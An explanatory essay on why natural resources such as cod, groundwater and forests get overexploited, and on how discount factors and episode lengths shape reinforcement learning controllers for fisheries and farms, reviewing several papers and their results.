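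The closure put 30,000 people out of work, and Owens, in *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* (Hakai Magazine), blames short-term thinking decades earlier. He describes modelling which suggests that careful management after 1977 could have led to a lasting catch of around 200,000 tonnes a year. Canada instead replaced the foreign trawlers with a heavily subsidised fleet of its own, which it then had to keep busy. Johnston (2005), in *The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use*, argues that subsidies do more than open access to cause the worst collapses. Falling catches would otherwise make fishing unprofitable, so boats would leave and the stock could recover, but subsidies keep the boats fishing.

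Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, link the subsidised fleet to the bad estimates. Optimistic long-term forecasts encourage people to build too many boats, and optimistic yearly assessments then set the quotas too high. Walters and Maguire recommend continued spending on independent surveys, and suggest closing large areas to fishing as an alternative to quotas that depend on knowing the size of the stock. Not everyone accepts that the trawler data were to blame. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* warns that nobody has checked all of the supposed lessons of the cod collapse against the data.

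### The High Plains aquifer and the Colorado River

The High Plains aquifer, also called the Ogallala, lies under about 450,000 square kilometres of eight US states and supplies 30% of the country's pumped groundwater. *Multi-Agent System for Groundwater Depletion Using Game Theory* (Huang, Janovsky and colleagues, 2016) reports that recharge replaces only 15% of what users pump. Refilling the aquifer would take an estimated 500 to 1,300 years.

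Unlike fish, groundwater left in place produces no growth, because rain refills an aquifer at roughly the same rate whether it is full or half empty. In the marginal-growth rule, F′(s) is therefore zero, and any positive discount rate favours pumping until the falling water table makes the next cubic metre too expensive to lift. Even a careful sole owner would probably draw the aquifer down, so the dispute is about how fast and how far.

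Huang and colleagues blame rivalry between farmers for how fast groundwater is used. Water flows underground from one farm to the next, so a farmer who saves some loses part of it to the neighbours. They simulated five neighbouring farms in Kansas that could grow corn, sorghum or wheat, with each farmer maximising their own profit. When the simulation included limits like those that Kansas has allowed groups of local users to adopt since 2012, the farmers' combined profit rose slightly. This is evidence of rivalry within the model, because limits would have lowered their profit if they had already been managing the water as a single owner would.

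In 1980 the economists Micha Gisser and David Sánchez compared competitive pumping with the best possible management in a model of New Mexico's Pecos basin, and found almost no difference in total benefits. If the same is true of the High Plains, ending the competition between pumpers would not have saved much of the aquifer. Economists have argued ever since about how widely this result applies.

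Some authorities openly planned to deplete their groundwater. In the 1960s Colorado's groundwater commission tested each application for a new well by drawing a circle with a three-mile radius around the site. It refused the permit if pumping would use up more than 40% of the water under the circle in 25 years. Constant pumping at that limit would exhaust the water in about 62 years. The state's supreme court upheld the commission's method in 1970. In Texas, the water district around Lubbock adopted the goal of having at least half of the aquifer's 2010 thickness left in 2060.

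These rules require something to be left at the end, unlike a plan with no terminal value, but they don't settle what happens afterwards. If the Texan district renewed its goal in 2060 on the same terms, a quarter of the 2010 thickness could remain in 2110. The authorities decided to allow depletion at this pace, so it isn't a failure of enforcement.

The states that share the Colorado River overestimated its flow when they divided its water in 1922, because they relied on records from unusually wet years. Under that agreement and a 1944 treaty with Mexico, users are entitled to about 20 cubic kilometres a year, but the river has carried roughly 15 since 2000. Large reservoirs hid the shortfall for decades, partly because some states were slow to use their full shares. Lake Mead, one of those reservoirs, was nearly full around 2000 but had fallen to little more than a quarter of its capacity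 by the summer of 2022.

The managers knew about the shortfall long before that. Rules adopted in 2007 required cuts when Lake Mead fell below certain levels, but the largest cut for the US states downstream was about 0.6 cubic kilometres a year, less than half of the lake's usual yearly deficit. Deeper cuts needed agreement among states with strong legal claims to the water, so the managers' weak authority prolonged a shortfall that began with a wrong model.

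The 2007 rules cover operations only through 2026. Most of the decline came long before then, so the end date does not seem to have caused it. The end date did force a new negotiation, and the seven states missed a federal deadline in November 2025 to agree on new rules. In January 2026 the federal Bureau of Reclamation published a draft review of several alternatives.

### German forests and the interest on standing timber

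German foresters wanted a lasting supply of timber. In 1713 Hans Carl von Carlowitz, a mining official in Saxony, argued that people should fell wood no faster than it grows back. Over the next two centuries, foresters replaced much of the mixed woodland with rows of spruce and pine, which grew quickly and made future yields easy to calculate.

Foresters then disagreed about whether to charge interest on standing timber. In 1849 Martin Faustmann showed how to value land that will produce timber crops indefinitely, with later harvests discounted. About ten years later, Max Robert Pressler drew the practical conclusion. He argued that standing timber is capital, so the owner should charge interest on it and fell the trees once their growth in value no longer covers the interest on the timber and the land. His opponents wanted to maximize the average annual income from the whole forest without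 charging interest, which in modern terms is an average-reward objective.

The interest rate makes a large difference to the best felling age. For an imaginary stand of trees whose timber is worth t³e^(−0.02t) at age t, felling at 100 years gives the highest average yearly income, ignoring replanting costs. With interest at 1% the best age is 78 years, and at 3% it is 52.

Later crops of spruce often grew worse than the first. Eilhard Wiedemann documented the decline in Saxony in 1923, and the forester Richard Plochmann later put the loss at 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters had expected each crop to grow like the last one, and the damage took about a century to become clear. Single-species stands are also vulnerable to storms, drought and bark beetles, which have killed large areas of German spruce since 2018. The evidence doesn't support blaming the foresters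 who charged interest for ruining the forests or crediting their opponents with saving them.

Charging interest may have made this worse, because it favours fast-growing trees and more frequent replanting. Yet the switch to conifers had begun decades before Pressler wrote. A forester who charged no interest but trusted the same growth forecasts would also have had good reason to plant spruce.

### Is overexploitation inevitable?

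The fisheries scientist Peter Larkin thought the usual management target was a large part of the problem. In *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977), he argued that fishing for the largest sustainable catch leaves few older spawners, so a run of bad years can cause a collapse. Where a fleet catches several stocks together, the less productive ones can disappear while the total still looks healthy. A manager also cannot maximise the catch of every species at once when some of them eat the others. Larkin's point about mixed stocks fits the blue whale's fate under the pooled quota very well. It does less to explain the cod, because Canada's 20% target was already more cautious than maximum sustained yield.

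In *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993), Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters argued that people inevitably overexploit resources, often to the point of collapse. They blamed short-sightedness and greed, but their argument depends just as much on uncertainty and politics. Natural fluctuations hide the effects of overuse until it is severe, and scientists can't run controlled experiments on a whole ocean, so they rarely agree in time. The prospect of wealth also gives the industry political power. It invests in more boats in good years and asks the government for help in bad ones, so capacity rises and seldom falls. They advised acting before scientists agree, preferring actions that can be reversed, and distrusting any claim that a level of use is sustainable.

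Andrew Rosenberg and colleagues replied in the same year that sustainable use was achievable. Later evidence from fisheries supports them, at least where governments manage the stocks closely, and shows that "inevitably" was too strong. In 2020 Hilborn himself led a study of assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's marine catch. On average these stocks were increasing, and they were in better condition where management was more intensive. The other half comes from unassessed stocks, many of which are probably doing worse.

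### Failures of automated controllers

None of the five cases involved an automated controller. The cod fishery came closest because computer models estimated the stock, but ministers set the quotas.

Automatic controls have failed in a water operation, though on a much shorter timescale. The Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri pumps water into a mountaintop reservoir to generate power later. On 14 December 2005, the automatic controls kept the pumps running after the reservoir was full because the level sensors had come loose and their readings were too low. Water poured over the wall and broke it, and the reservoir emptied within about half an hour. Like the cod quotas, the pumping was based on a wrong estimate of the stock, so a controller with a lower discount rate would have made the same mistake.

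## Why are learning agents trained with shorter horizons than their designers care about?

A designer who wants a fishery controller to account for catches thirty years away may still train it with a discount factor, gamma, that gives those catches almost no weight. This can be reasonable because gamma is used in two ways. The evaluation gamma sets how much later rewards count when people judge the finished policy. The training gamma is a setting in the algorithm that searches for the policy, and a lower value sometimes improves the search.

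Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) note in *POMRL* that researchers who train agents to play Atari video games, a standard test for RL, usually score the agents with a discount factor (gamma) of 1 but train them with a smaller one. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents built on neural networks generally perform much more stably when trained with a smaller gamma, even when the goal involves no discounting.

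A lower training gamma can also change what the agent does. Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025), in *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, trained an agent to steer a toy economy into the "doughnut", the range of policies that meet people's basic needs without exhausting the environment. The policies form a 10-by-10 grid of consumption and efficiency levels, which the agent crosses step by step. It starts far from the doughnut, where the scores of neighbouring squares don't show which direction to take. After training, agents with gammas of 0.5 and 0.8 followed different strategies. A reward ten steps away keeps 11% of its weight at 0.8 but only 0.1% at 0.5, so the agent with the lower gamma has little basis for choosing its first move.

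This is only a small demonstration. Each step is a change of policy, not a year of resource use, and each square's score already averages over a whole simulated run, so the agents were not deciding how fast to use up a stock.

### Why learning is harder with a gamma near 1

The standard methods need many more sweeps when gamma is close to 1, and *EVAL* (2025) describes the computation required as growing in proportion to the effective horizon.

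A longer horizon also makes the discounted return noisier. Suppose catches vary randomly and independently from year to year, with the same standard deviation each year. The standard deviation of the discounted return is then 2.3 times that of a single catch at γ = 0.9, and 7.1 times at γ = 0.99. If this year's quota mostly affects the next few catches, its effect on the return is about the same size in both cases, but the agent needs nearly ten times as many simulated runs to detect it at γ = 0.99.

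Another difficulty is that the agent learns from its own estimates. It can't wait for an endless sum of rewards, so it adds up a few real ones and uses its current estimate for the rest. When that estimate changes, so does the target the agent is learning to match. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) calculates that a change in the estimate 32 steps ahead affects the present target 21 times as strongly at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9.

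Late consequences are also rare in the training data. An agent that chooses each year's quota at random from five options, including zero, has about a 1 in 10 million chance of keeping a fishery closed for ten years in a row. It may never see a depleted stock recover, and a high gamma does not help it value an outcome it has not seen.

Recent experiments show the same trade-off. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent adjusts the settings of a search program, larger gammas made long-range planning easier but learning less stable. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that performance on some simulated robot tasks declines at large gammas, even after a correction that subtracts the average reward.

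Better algorithms may remove part of the problem by giving an agent some of the stability of a short horizon while keeping its long-term goal. Che and colleagues trained four networks side by side, with γ set to 0.75, 0.92, 0.97 and 0.99. Each network passed what it had learned about the situation to the next one up, and only the network with γ = 0.99 chose the actions. This improved the typical final score on 40 of 57 Atari games, and the average gain was smaller when all four networks used 0.99.

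### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

Even with unlimited computing power, a designer might do better with a low training gamma. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that estimates the transition rule from data and then finds the best policy for the estimated rule. The paper measures the agent's *planning loss*, which is how much worse that policy does in the real system than the best possible policy, judged by the evaluation gamma.

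They proved that the loss is probably no larger than the sum of two terms:

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/p) / 2n]

Here γₑ is the evaluation gamma, γ is the training gamma, and R is the largest possible reward per step. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of times each action appears in the data for each state, and p is the chance that the bound fails. N is the number of policies that are best under at least one transition rule.

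The term before the plus sign is the loss from ignoring late rewards, and it disappears when γ equals γₑ. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows quickly with γ, since 2/(1 − γ)² is 200 at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. Halving this second term takes four times as much data.

Jiang and colleagues call this problem *overfitting*, or fitting chance patterns in the data, because it depends on N, the number of candidate policies. At γ = 0 there is normally only one candidate, the policy that takes the highest immediate reward and needs no forecast. As γ rises, N grows until almost every possible policy is a candidate. With more candidates, it is more likely that one looks best only because of errors in the model.

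Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and an evaluation gamma of 0.99. With 5 to 50 short records of experience, the best training gamma averaged about 0.4 to 0.65. It rose with more data and would reach 0.99 with unlimited data. When the model was accurate but the planner could sample only some of the possible futures, the best planning depth similarly increased with the number of samples.

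The formula is more useful for showing the direction of the effect than for choosing a gamma. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted it for problems of this size, and it gives the full gamma of 0.99 only with more than about 900,000 observations of each action in each state. In their simulations, as in those of Jiang and colleagues, intermediate gammas did best with far less data.

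### Thirty years of fish data

If a fishery has thirty yearly observations and a designer divides the stock into ten levels and the quota into five, at least 20 of the 50 combinations of stock and quota never appear in the data. Managers also tend to set similar quotas at similar stock levels, so in practice more combinations would be missing.

Even with one observation of every combination, the formula would be useless here. For an evaluation γ of 0.99 and 95% confidence, the bound on loss is lowest at γ = 0, where it is 103 times the largest yearly reward, but no policy can lose more than 100 times that reward. If the reward is tonnes landed, the policy for γ = 0 is also to land the whole stock this year.

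The values from the random problems don't suit slow-moving resources either. With yearly steps, a gamma of 0.65 is a discount rate of 54%. At that rate, a manager following the marginal-growth rule would liquidate even a stock that can grow by 50% a year. In the random problems, each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a bad decision soon fade, whereas a depleted fish stock stays depleted for years.

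Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derived a bound that accounts for this difference. In their analysis, a short horizon does little harm when actions barely affect the next state, but a fishing quota directly affects next year's stock. However, they also found that short horizons may help more when the agent can't observe the state fully, as is usual in a fishery. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a short or long horizon is better for a fishery.

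Fisheries scientists usually fit a growth curve with two or three parameters instead of estimating every combination separately, and this can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the slow stock from the earlier examples has a true growth rate of 5%, but scientists estimate 4%. An owner who discounts the future at 1% should leave 40 tonnes. With the wrong growth rate, planning at 1% leaves 37.5 tonnes and gives a yearly catch of 1.17 tonnes, close to the ideal 1.2. Planning at 3% leaves 12.5 tonnes and gives a catch of 0.55. In this model the best escapement depends on the ratio of the discount rate to the growth rate, so an error in the growth rate matters less when the horizon is longer. A longer horizon does not similarly reduce the effect of an error in the stock estimate or in the shape of the curve.

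A designer can also limit overfitting without shortening the horizon:

- **Restrict the policy.** Arumugam and colleagues got similar benefits by planning as if some actions would be random, and they also tried simpler forms of policy. For a fishery, the simplest form is a single escapement.
- **Borrow knowledge.** Khetarpal and colleagues found that mixing accurate prior knowledge into the model lowered the loss and raised the best gamma. Records from similar fish stocks could play this role, if the stocks really are similar.
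- **Test several gammas on held-out data.** Jiang and colleagues came close to the best fixed gamma this way, judging every policy by the evaluation gamma. They warn that a small test set can flatter short-sighted policies, and thirty years split three ways leaves ten in each part.

### Maximising the average instead

Some researchers would drop discounting altogether. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is the wrong objective for a continuing task, which never ends or restarts, if the agent uses function approximation. An agent that uses function approximation represents its policy with a limited set of adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, because there are too many states to list.

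A policy's discounted value depends on the state from which the agent starts. If the agent can store a separate action for every state, one policy is best from every starting state. With function approximation, the agent usually can't represent that policy, and each policy it can represent may do better from some states and worse from others. For example, if a controller can only choose one fixed percentage of the stock to catch every year, a low percentage may be best for a depleted stock and a higher one for a full stock. Choosing the best percentage overall then requires deciding how much weight to give each starting stock.

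Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state's discounted value by how often the agent visits that state. The weighted sum equals the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Changing γ therefore doesn't change how the sum ranks policies, so they recommend maximising the average reward directly.

One objection to counting only the state in which the agent starts is that a long-lived agent may never return there. I find nothing wrong with counting only that state for a fishery.

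The manager has one actual stock today, and the discounted value of a policy from that stock is a well-defined number to maximise. Whether the early years deserve extra weight is then a matter of preference that can't be settled mathematically.

An average-reward algorithm keeps a running estimate of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward. The differences can have a finite sum without any discounting. In differential Q-learning, one of the simpler versions, Q is the estimated value of taking an action in a state. After each step, the algorithm adjusts Q in proportion to

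reward − r̄ + (highest Q in the next state) − (Q of the action just taken)

where r̄ is the running average, which the algorithm adjusts in the same direction.

Average-reward algorithms have recently done well on standard tests. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) adapts a popular discounted algorithm and tests the new version on six simulated robots that walk, run, hop or swim. Over 20 runs per task, the new version learned faster and reached better final scores than three earlier average-reward algorithms. The discounted original scored poorly on the swimming robot at the default gamma of 0.99 and solved the task only after careful tuning. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) applies differential Q-learning to tasks with formal rules about long-run behaviour. This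 approach reliably found the best policies without any restarts, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

The theory is less developed than the theory of discounting. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant recent progress on performance guarantees but says many fundamental statistical questions remain open. The robot tests also provide little evidence about slow resources, because a walking robot repeats its movements within seconds and its average reward soon settles.

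### What the average leaves out

The *mixing time* of a system is roughly the number of steps before its starting state stops mattering. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) explains that no algorithm can learn faster than the mixing time of the best policy allows. Designers often can't wait that long between updates, so the agent learns from runs that still depend on their starting state, and it becomes short-sighted again.

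For example, the slow stock needs about sixty years without fishing to grow from 5 tonnes to 50, the size that gives the highest average catch. If an algorithm evaluated the policy of not fishing until the stock reaches 50 tonnes on a 20-year run starting from 5, it would record an average catch of zero.

The convergence guarantee for differential Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but an extinct stock can't recover. If every policy carries even a 0.1% yearly risk of permanent collapse, the stock eventually disappears under all of them. Every policy then has a long-run average reward of zero, so the objective can't distinguish careful policies from reckless ones.

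Restarting the simulator after a collapse hides this problem and can make it worse. When a robot falls, Adamczyk and colleagues' algorithm subtracts about one average step's reward and starts again. In a fishery with yearly steps, an agent could catch the whole stock, lose one average year's catch as a penalty, and start again with a new stock.

Even without these problems, average reward ignores any finite transition period. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes that the criterion "carries no information about the relative desirability of individual states". An agent that maximises it will therefore accept any temporary loss for any permanent gain. Rebuilding the slow stock to 45 tonnes instead of 50 would reopen the fishery about four years sooner and lower the yearly catch by 0.0125 tonnes. The agent would still choose the longer closure, although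 the larger yearly catch would take about 400 years to make up for the four extra years without fishing.

When policies with fast and slow recoveries tie for the highest average reward, a designer can choose the one that collects the most reward along the way. A discounting agent does this without a separate rule if its gamma is close enough to 1, but raising gamma that high brings back the learning problems that led designers to lower it.

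## What horizons do fishery and farm controllers use?

Researchers who train controllers for fisheries and farms tend to describe the fish or the crop in detail but barely mention the discount factor, gamma. Often the best guide to its value is the default in their software, usually 0.99. For an agent that sets one quota a year, this is equivalent to a discount rate of about 1% a year, which is lower than most fishing companies use.

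Five papers show the range. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained one agent to set fishing quotas, which they later tried on Argentine hake, and another to protect an ecosystem from sudden collapse. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) moves on to three interacting species. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) studies walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta. For farming, *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) presents a simulator for annual crops and fruit trees, and *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to run simulated farms.

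In the table, "not stated" means that the paper's main text gives no value.

| Task | Time step | Episode length | Training gamma | Yearly discount rate | Value of the stock or soil left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota for one species | Year | 100 years | Not stated; default 0.99 | About 1% | None |
| Ecosystem near collapse | Year | 500 years | Not stated; default 0.99 | About 1% | None |
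| Quotas with three species | Year | 200 years, or until near-extinction | Not stated; default 0.99 | About 1% | None, but near-extinction brings a penalty |
| Walleye | Year | 1,000 years | Not stated; default 0.99 | About 1% | None |
| Annual crops and fruit trees | Day, unless changed | One season or several years | Tuned by experiment | About 3,800% if 0.99 | None by default |
| Language model, one crop | A few days | One season | Not stated; default 1 | 0% | None |
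| Language model, crop rotation | Year | 19 years | Not stated; default 1 | 0% | None |

Some of these defaults are more likely than others to be the values the researchers used. The three-species researchers kept every default of their training library, Ray, whose default gamma is 0.99. The walleye researchers used Stable-Baselines3, where the default for their algorithm, PPO, is also 0.99. TD3, the one-species agent's algorithm, has the same default, but Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also describe tuning such settings, so they may have used another value. Gui and colleagues include a gamma in their objective, but VeRL, the library they used for the language model, does not discount by default.

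The time limit can make the fishery agents a little less patient than the table suggests. None of them observes the year, so if the software treats the last year as a true ending, a 100-year limit adds about 1 percentage point to the yearly discount rate, a 200-year limit 0.5 points and a 1,000-year limit 0.1 points. Lapeyrolerie (2022), the published version of the first study, plots the fishery over 100 steps and the ecosystem over 500.

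### Fish that grow quickly

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues treated an escapement of half the maximum stock as optimal for their one-species agent. This is the target for an owner who doesn't discount. A low gamma in training should have pulled the agent's escapement below this target, but it ended up slightly above, so the small error probably did not come from discounting. They found the largest deviations at big stocks, which the agent rarely encountered in their simulations.

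Any rule that stops fishing at about half of the maximum stock, with or without machine learning, would have set lower quotas than managers who kept fishing as the hake declined. The hake comparison is therefore good evidence that the managers took more than a standard target allowed, but it provides little evidence about whether learned controllers are patient.

The ecosystem task is a better test of patience. Conditions worsen slightly each year, and past a threshold the ecosystem drops to a poor state from which recovery is expensive. The manager can pay to hold back the decline, at a cost that rises with the square of the effort. The researchers compared their agent with a policy that exactly cancels each year's decline. The agent spent much more at the start, so its total reward lagged until about year 200. It gave up on three of the 100 simulated ecosystems. A benefit 200 years away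 keeps 13% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and less than 0.01% at γ = 0.95, so an agent trained at 0.95 would probably have invested less.

In the three-species study, two kinds of fish compete with each other and a predator eats both. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared their agent with two standard rules, a fixed escapement and catching a fixed share of the stock each year. When the fleet caught only one of the three species, all the policies did about equally well. When it caught both competitors, the agent beat both rules, and it still did when the growth rate of one species fell by half over a century. The agent's policy resembled an escapement rule whose target depends on the numbers of the other species. A fixed escapement did worst, and many of its runs ended early because a species came close to extinction.

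The reward in that study is the weight of fish landed. If any species falls to 0.05 or less, the run ends with a penalty of 100 divided by the number of the year. In year 10 the penalty is 10, equal to forty years of the largest catch that one species could sustain without predators. By year 200 it is 0.5, or two years of that catch.

Both reasons to avoid a collapse, the penalty and the lost future catches, therefore weaken as the run goes on. An agent that knew the date could fish both stocks down almost to the threshold in year 200 without penalty. The only protection is that the agent observes only the three stocks, so it has to use the same rule every year, and a rule that fished the stocks down in year 200 would also do so in year 1. A designer might well add the year to the inputs, for example to help the agent cope with a changing growth rate, which would remove this protection.

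Gamma probably mattered very little here because the simulated fish grow so fast. A scarce stock of either species can double in a year. Without predators, the marginal-growth rule gives an escapement of 49.5% of the maximum stock at γ = 0.99 and 47.4% at γ = 0.95. An owner would liquidate the stock only at a gamma of 0.5 or below, compared with about 0.95 for the slow stock in the earlier examples. The agent kept its lead over fixed escapement when the researchers randomly changed the ecological parameters, typically by up to 20%, but they did not vary gamma. With fish like these, they would have had to lower it a long way to see any harm. Good results on fast-growing stocks are therefore weak evidence about how such agents would manage slow-growing species such as orange roughy or whales.

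### A thousand years of walleye

Alberta sets yearly catch limits for walleye in 15 to 30 lakes and gives out the licences by lottery. The stocks depend heavily on rare good years. In the model of Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, each year has a 2.5% chance of producing a year class (the fish born in one year) 10 to 30 times larger than normal, which happens once every 40 years on average. A 20-year simulation would include no such year about 60% of the time. The researchers ran theirs for 1,000 years, long enough to include about 25 of these years on average.

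The paper scores each policy by adding up the yearly results without discounting, for three goals. The first is total catch. The second is steady catches, measured by raising each year's catch to the power of 0.6 before adding, so two yearly catches of 1 score 2, while a catch of 2 followed by nothing scores about 1.5. (The paper calls this exponent γ, but it is not a discount factor.) The third is trophy fishing, which counts only fish in age classes above 10.

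There were four types of policy:

- A constant fishing rate takes the same proportion every year.
- The default precautionary rule, based on Canadian guidance, bans fishing at low stocks and raises the rate in a straight line up to a maximum.
- The optimised precautionary rule has the same shape, but the researchers searched for the best thresholds and maximum rate.
- The RL policy is a neural network trained with PPO. One version sees only the stock, and another also sees the average weight of the fish.

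The scores are averages over 500 simulations:

| Policy | Total catch | Steady catches | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fishing rate | 71.7 | 173.8 | 35.3 |
| Default precautionary rule | 85.6 | 94.6 | 38.2 |
| Optimised precautionary rule | 105.7 | 189.4 | 39.2 |
| RL, sees the stock | 98.3 | 189.8 | 36.1 |
| RL, sees the stock and average weight | 95.8 | 135.0 | 78.7 |

The paper has the two precautionary rules the other way round in its table, but the table's labels are almost certainly switched. According to the paper's text, the optimised rule has the highest total catch. The other rule is a special case of the optimised rule, so the optimised rule could hardly do much worse.

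If the researchers used the default discount factor, γ = 0.99, they did not train the RL agents for exactly the goal on which they scored them. The scores count all 1,000 years equally, but at γ = 0.99 a catch in year 40 has about two-thirds of its full weight and a catch in year 500 has less than 1%. The researchers tuned the simpler rules directly on the undiscounted totals, which gave those rules a small advantage.

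I doubt that this explains much of the gap in total catch between the optimised rule and the better RL agent.

Walleye in the model become easy to catch at around age five, and at γ = 0.99 a reward five years away still keeps about 95% of its value. The steady-catch scores also point to an ordinary training problem. The agent that sees average fish weight scored 135, against 190 for the agent that doesn't, though it could have done as well by ignoring the weight. The 7-point gap in total catch is too large to be luck over 500 simulations, although the researchers treat scores within one standard deviation as similar. Retraining with γ = 0.999 would show how much of that gap comes from discounting.

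Even with no discounting, the rule optimised for total catch allows heavy fishing when stocks are high. It sets a fishing rate of 0.80 at high stocks, against 0.07 for the default rule, and bans fishing at low ones. Fish in large year classes eventually die whether or not anyone catches them, so a patient manager has good reason to fish hard while they last.

In trophy fishing, RL scored about twice as high as any other policy. A drop in average weight probably means that a big year class of young fish has arrived. At such times, the agent mostly stopped fishing until those fish had grown, then caught them in a pulse. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten years away keeps about 90% of its weight. At γ = 0.65, a value that did well in Jiang and colleagues' random problems, it would keep just over 1%, and waiting would make no sense. The Quantitative Fisheries Center's *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest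 Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, a briefing on the project, concludes that RL could not beat the classic rules on yield or steadiness but did beat standard rules on more complex goals.

### One season or many years

Farm controllers have mostly used far shorter horizons. Solow and colleagues describe CropGym, in which an agent decides how much nitrogen to give winter wheat, and gym-DSSAT, in which it fertilises and irrigates maize. Each simulates a single annual crop. CyclesGym runs for several years, so an agent can learn to rotate maize and soybeans. WOFOSTGym simulates 23 annual crops and two perennial ones over multiple years, including the dormant season, when growers of perennials make important decisions.

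WOFOSTGym's default step is one day, and users can lengthen it to several weeks. A longer step with the same gamma makes the agent discount distant rewards less. At γ = 0.99, a pear harvest three years away keeps 21% of its weight with weekly steps but 0.002% with daily steps. Solow and colleagues report that standard RL algorithms struggle in their simulator with long horizons and delayed feedback. They tuned their settings by experiment, so gamma isn't necessarily the cause, but a default gamma is worth checking before using the simulator.

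Heavy discounting also has different effects in farming and fishing. A fishing agent that discounts more usually takes more now, whereas a farming agent often has to spend money on inputs such as fertiliser in spring and gets the return at harvest. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, a dose applied 150 days before harvest has to add 4.5 times its cost in crop value to look worthwhile. A farming agent that discounts heavily therefore uses too little fertiliser, which hurts the farmer, though it may benefit the nearest river.

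The same γ covers very different lengths of time in greenhouses and forests. A greenhouse controller that adjusts the heating every five minutes at γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of about eight hours, though tomatoes take months to grow. A forest controller that acts once a year at the same γ gives timber felled in 80 years 45% of the weight of timber felled now.

### AgriManager's 19-year rotation

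Gui and colleagues connected three crop simulators to one text interface, so that a language model can read a description of the farm's state and reply with a decision. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. In most tasks the model decides every few days whether to fertilise or irrigate, and by default the reward is the profit from one season.

The only long task is a 19-year rotation of corn and soybeans. At the start of each year, the model picks the crop and the planting week. The reward is gross revenue, the value of the harvest before costs. The researchers trained the model on prices that did not strongly favour either crop, then also tested it with high corn prices and with high soybean prices.

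Scores are scaled so that 0 matches taking the "zero action" at every decision and 1 matches a scripted corn and soybean rotation. After training, the language model scored 1.07, with or without writing out its reasoning before deciding. Before training, it scored 0.54 without written reasoning and 0.16 with it. A conventional neural network trained with PPO scored 0.99.

Beating a sensible rotation is a good result but weak evidence of long-term planning, because much of the benefit of rotating crops arrives the next year, when corn follows soybeans. An agent that looks two or three years ahead might do nearly as well over 19 years as one that plans for all 19. Training the same model on three-year runs and scoring it over 19 years would test this.

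In the one-season tasks, the model scored between 4.4 and 5.4 on a similar scale after most changes to the variables it was given, such as renaming them or leaving out the weather. Its score fell to 0.94 when the researchers removed the four variables on the state of resources, which show whether the crop needs anything. The goal and the season were the same, but the model could no longer tell when applying an input was worth its cost. Canada's cod managers had a similar problem, and a longer horizon would not have solved it in either case.

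Without written reasoning, the model often got stuck doing nothing in the tasks where inputs cost money. Gui and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Heavy discounting would cause the same mistake, so a farm controller that applies too little fertiliser doesn't necessarily have a high discount rate.

### What a one-season reward leaves out

When the reward covers only one season, the agent's effects on the soil have no consequences after the harvest, because the next episode starts with soil provided by the simulator rather than the soil the agent left.

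Crops never absorb all of the nitrogen in fertiliser, and what remains can feed next year's crop or wash into groundwater and rivers. If 40 kilograms per hectare are left after the harvest and half of that stays in the soil over winter, the farmer can buy 20 kilograms less per hectare next spring. A one-season reward counts neither this saving nor the pollution from the other half, so it can make the agent apply too little fertiliser if the saving is larger, or too much if the harm from pollution is larger. The reward also gives the agent no reason to preserve the soil's own nitrogen, which is free to use this year but expensive to rebuild.

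Soil carbon changes more slowly. It is the main component of organic matter, which helps soil hold water and nutrients, and farming can deplete it over decades. If spreading compost costs 20 per hectare once and raises the value of every later harvest by 1, an agent with a one-season reward would never do it. An agent at the start of a 19-year run wouldn't either, even with no discounting, because it would get back only 18. With no end date and a discount rate of 1%, the same gain is worth 100, and the compost would still break even at 5%. For this decision, the end date discourages investment more than a fairly high discount rate does.

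Perennial plants are the clearest case for a long planning horizon. Pear trees take several years to bear much fruit and then produce for decades, so an agent that planned only one season ahead would count the cost of planting but none of the income, and would never plant an orchard.

A longer episode doesn't correct for effects that the reward leaves out. Soybeans need little fertiliser because they get much of their nitrogen from the air, but AgriManager's model gets no credit for this saving because its reward is gross revenue, which excludes costs. The reward also gives the soil no value after year 19. If the model can detect the last year, its best choice then is the crop with the highest revenue, regardless of the effect on the soil.

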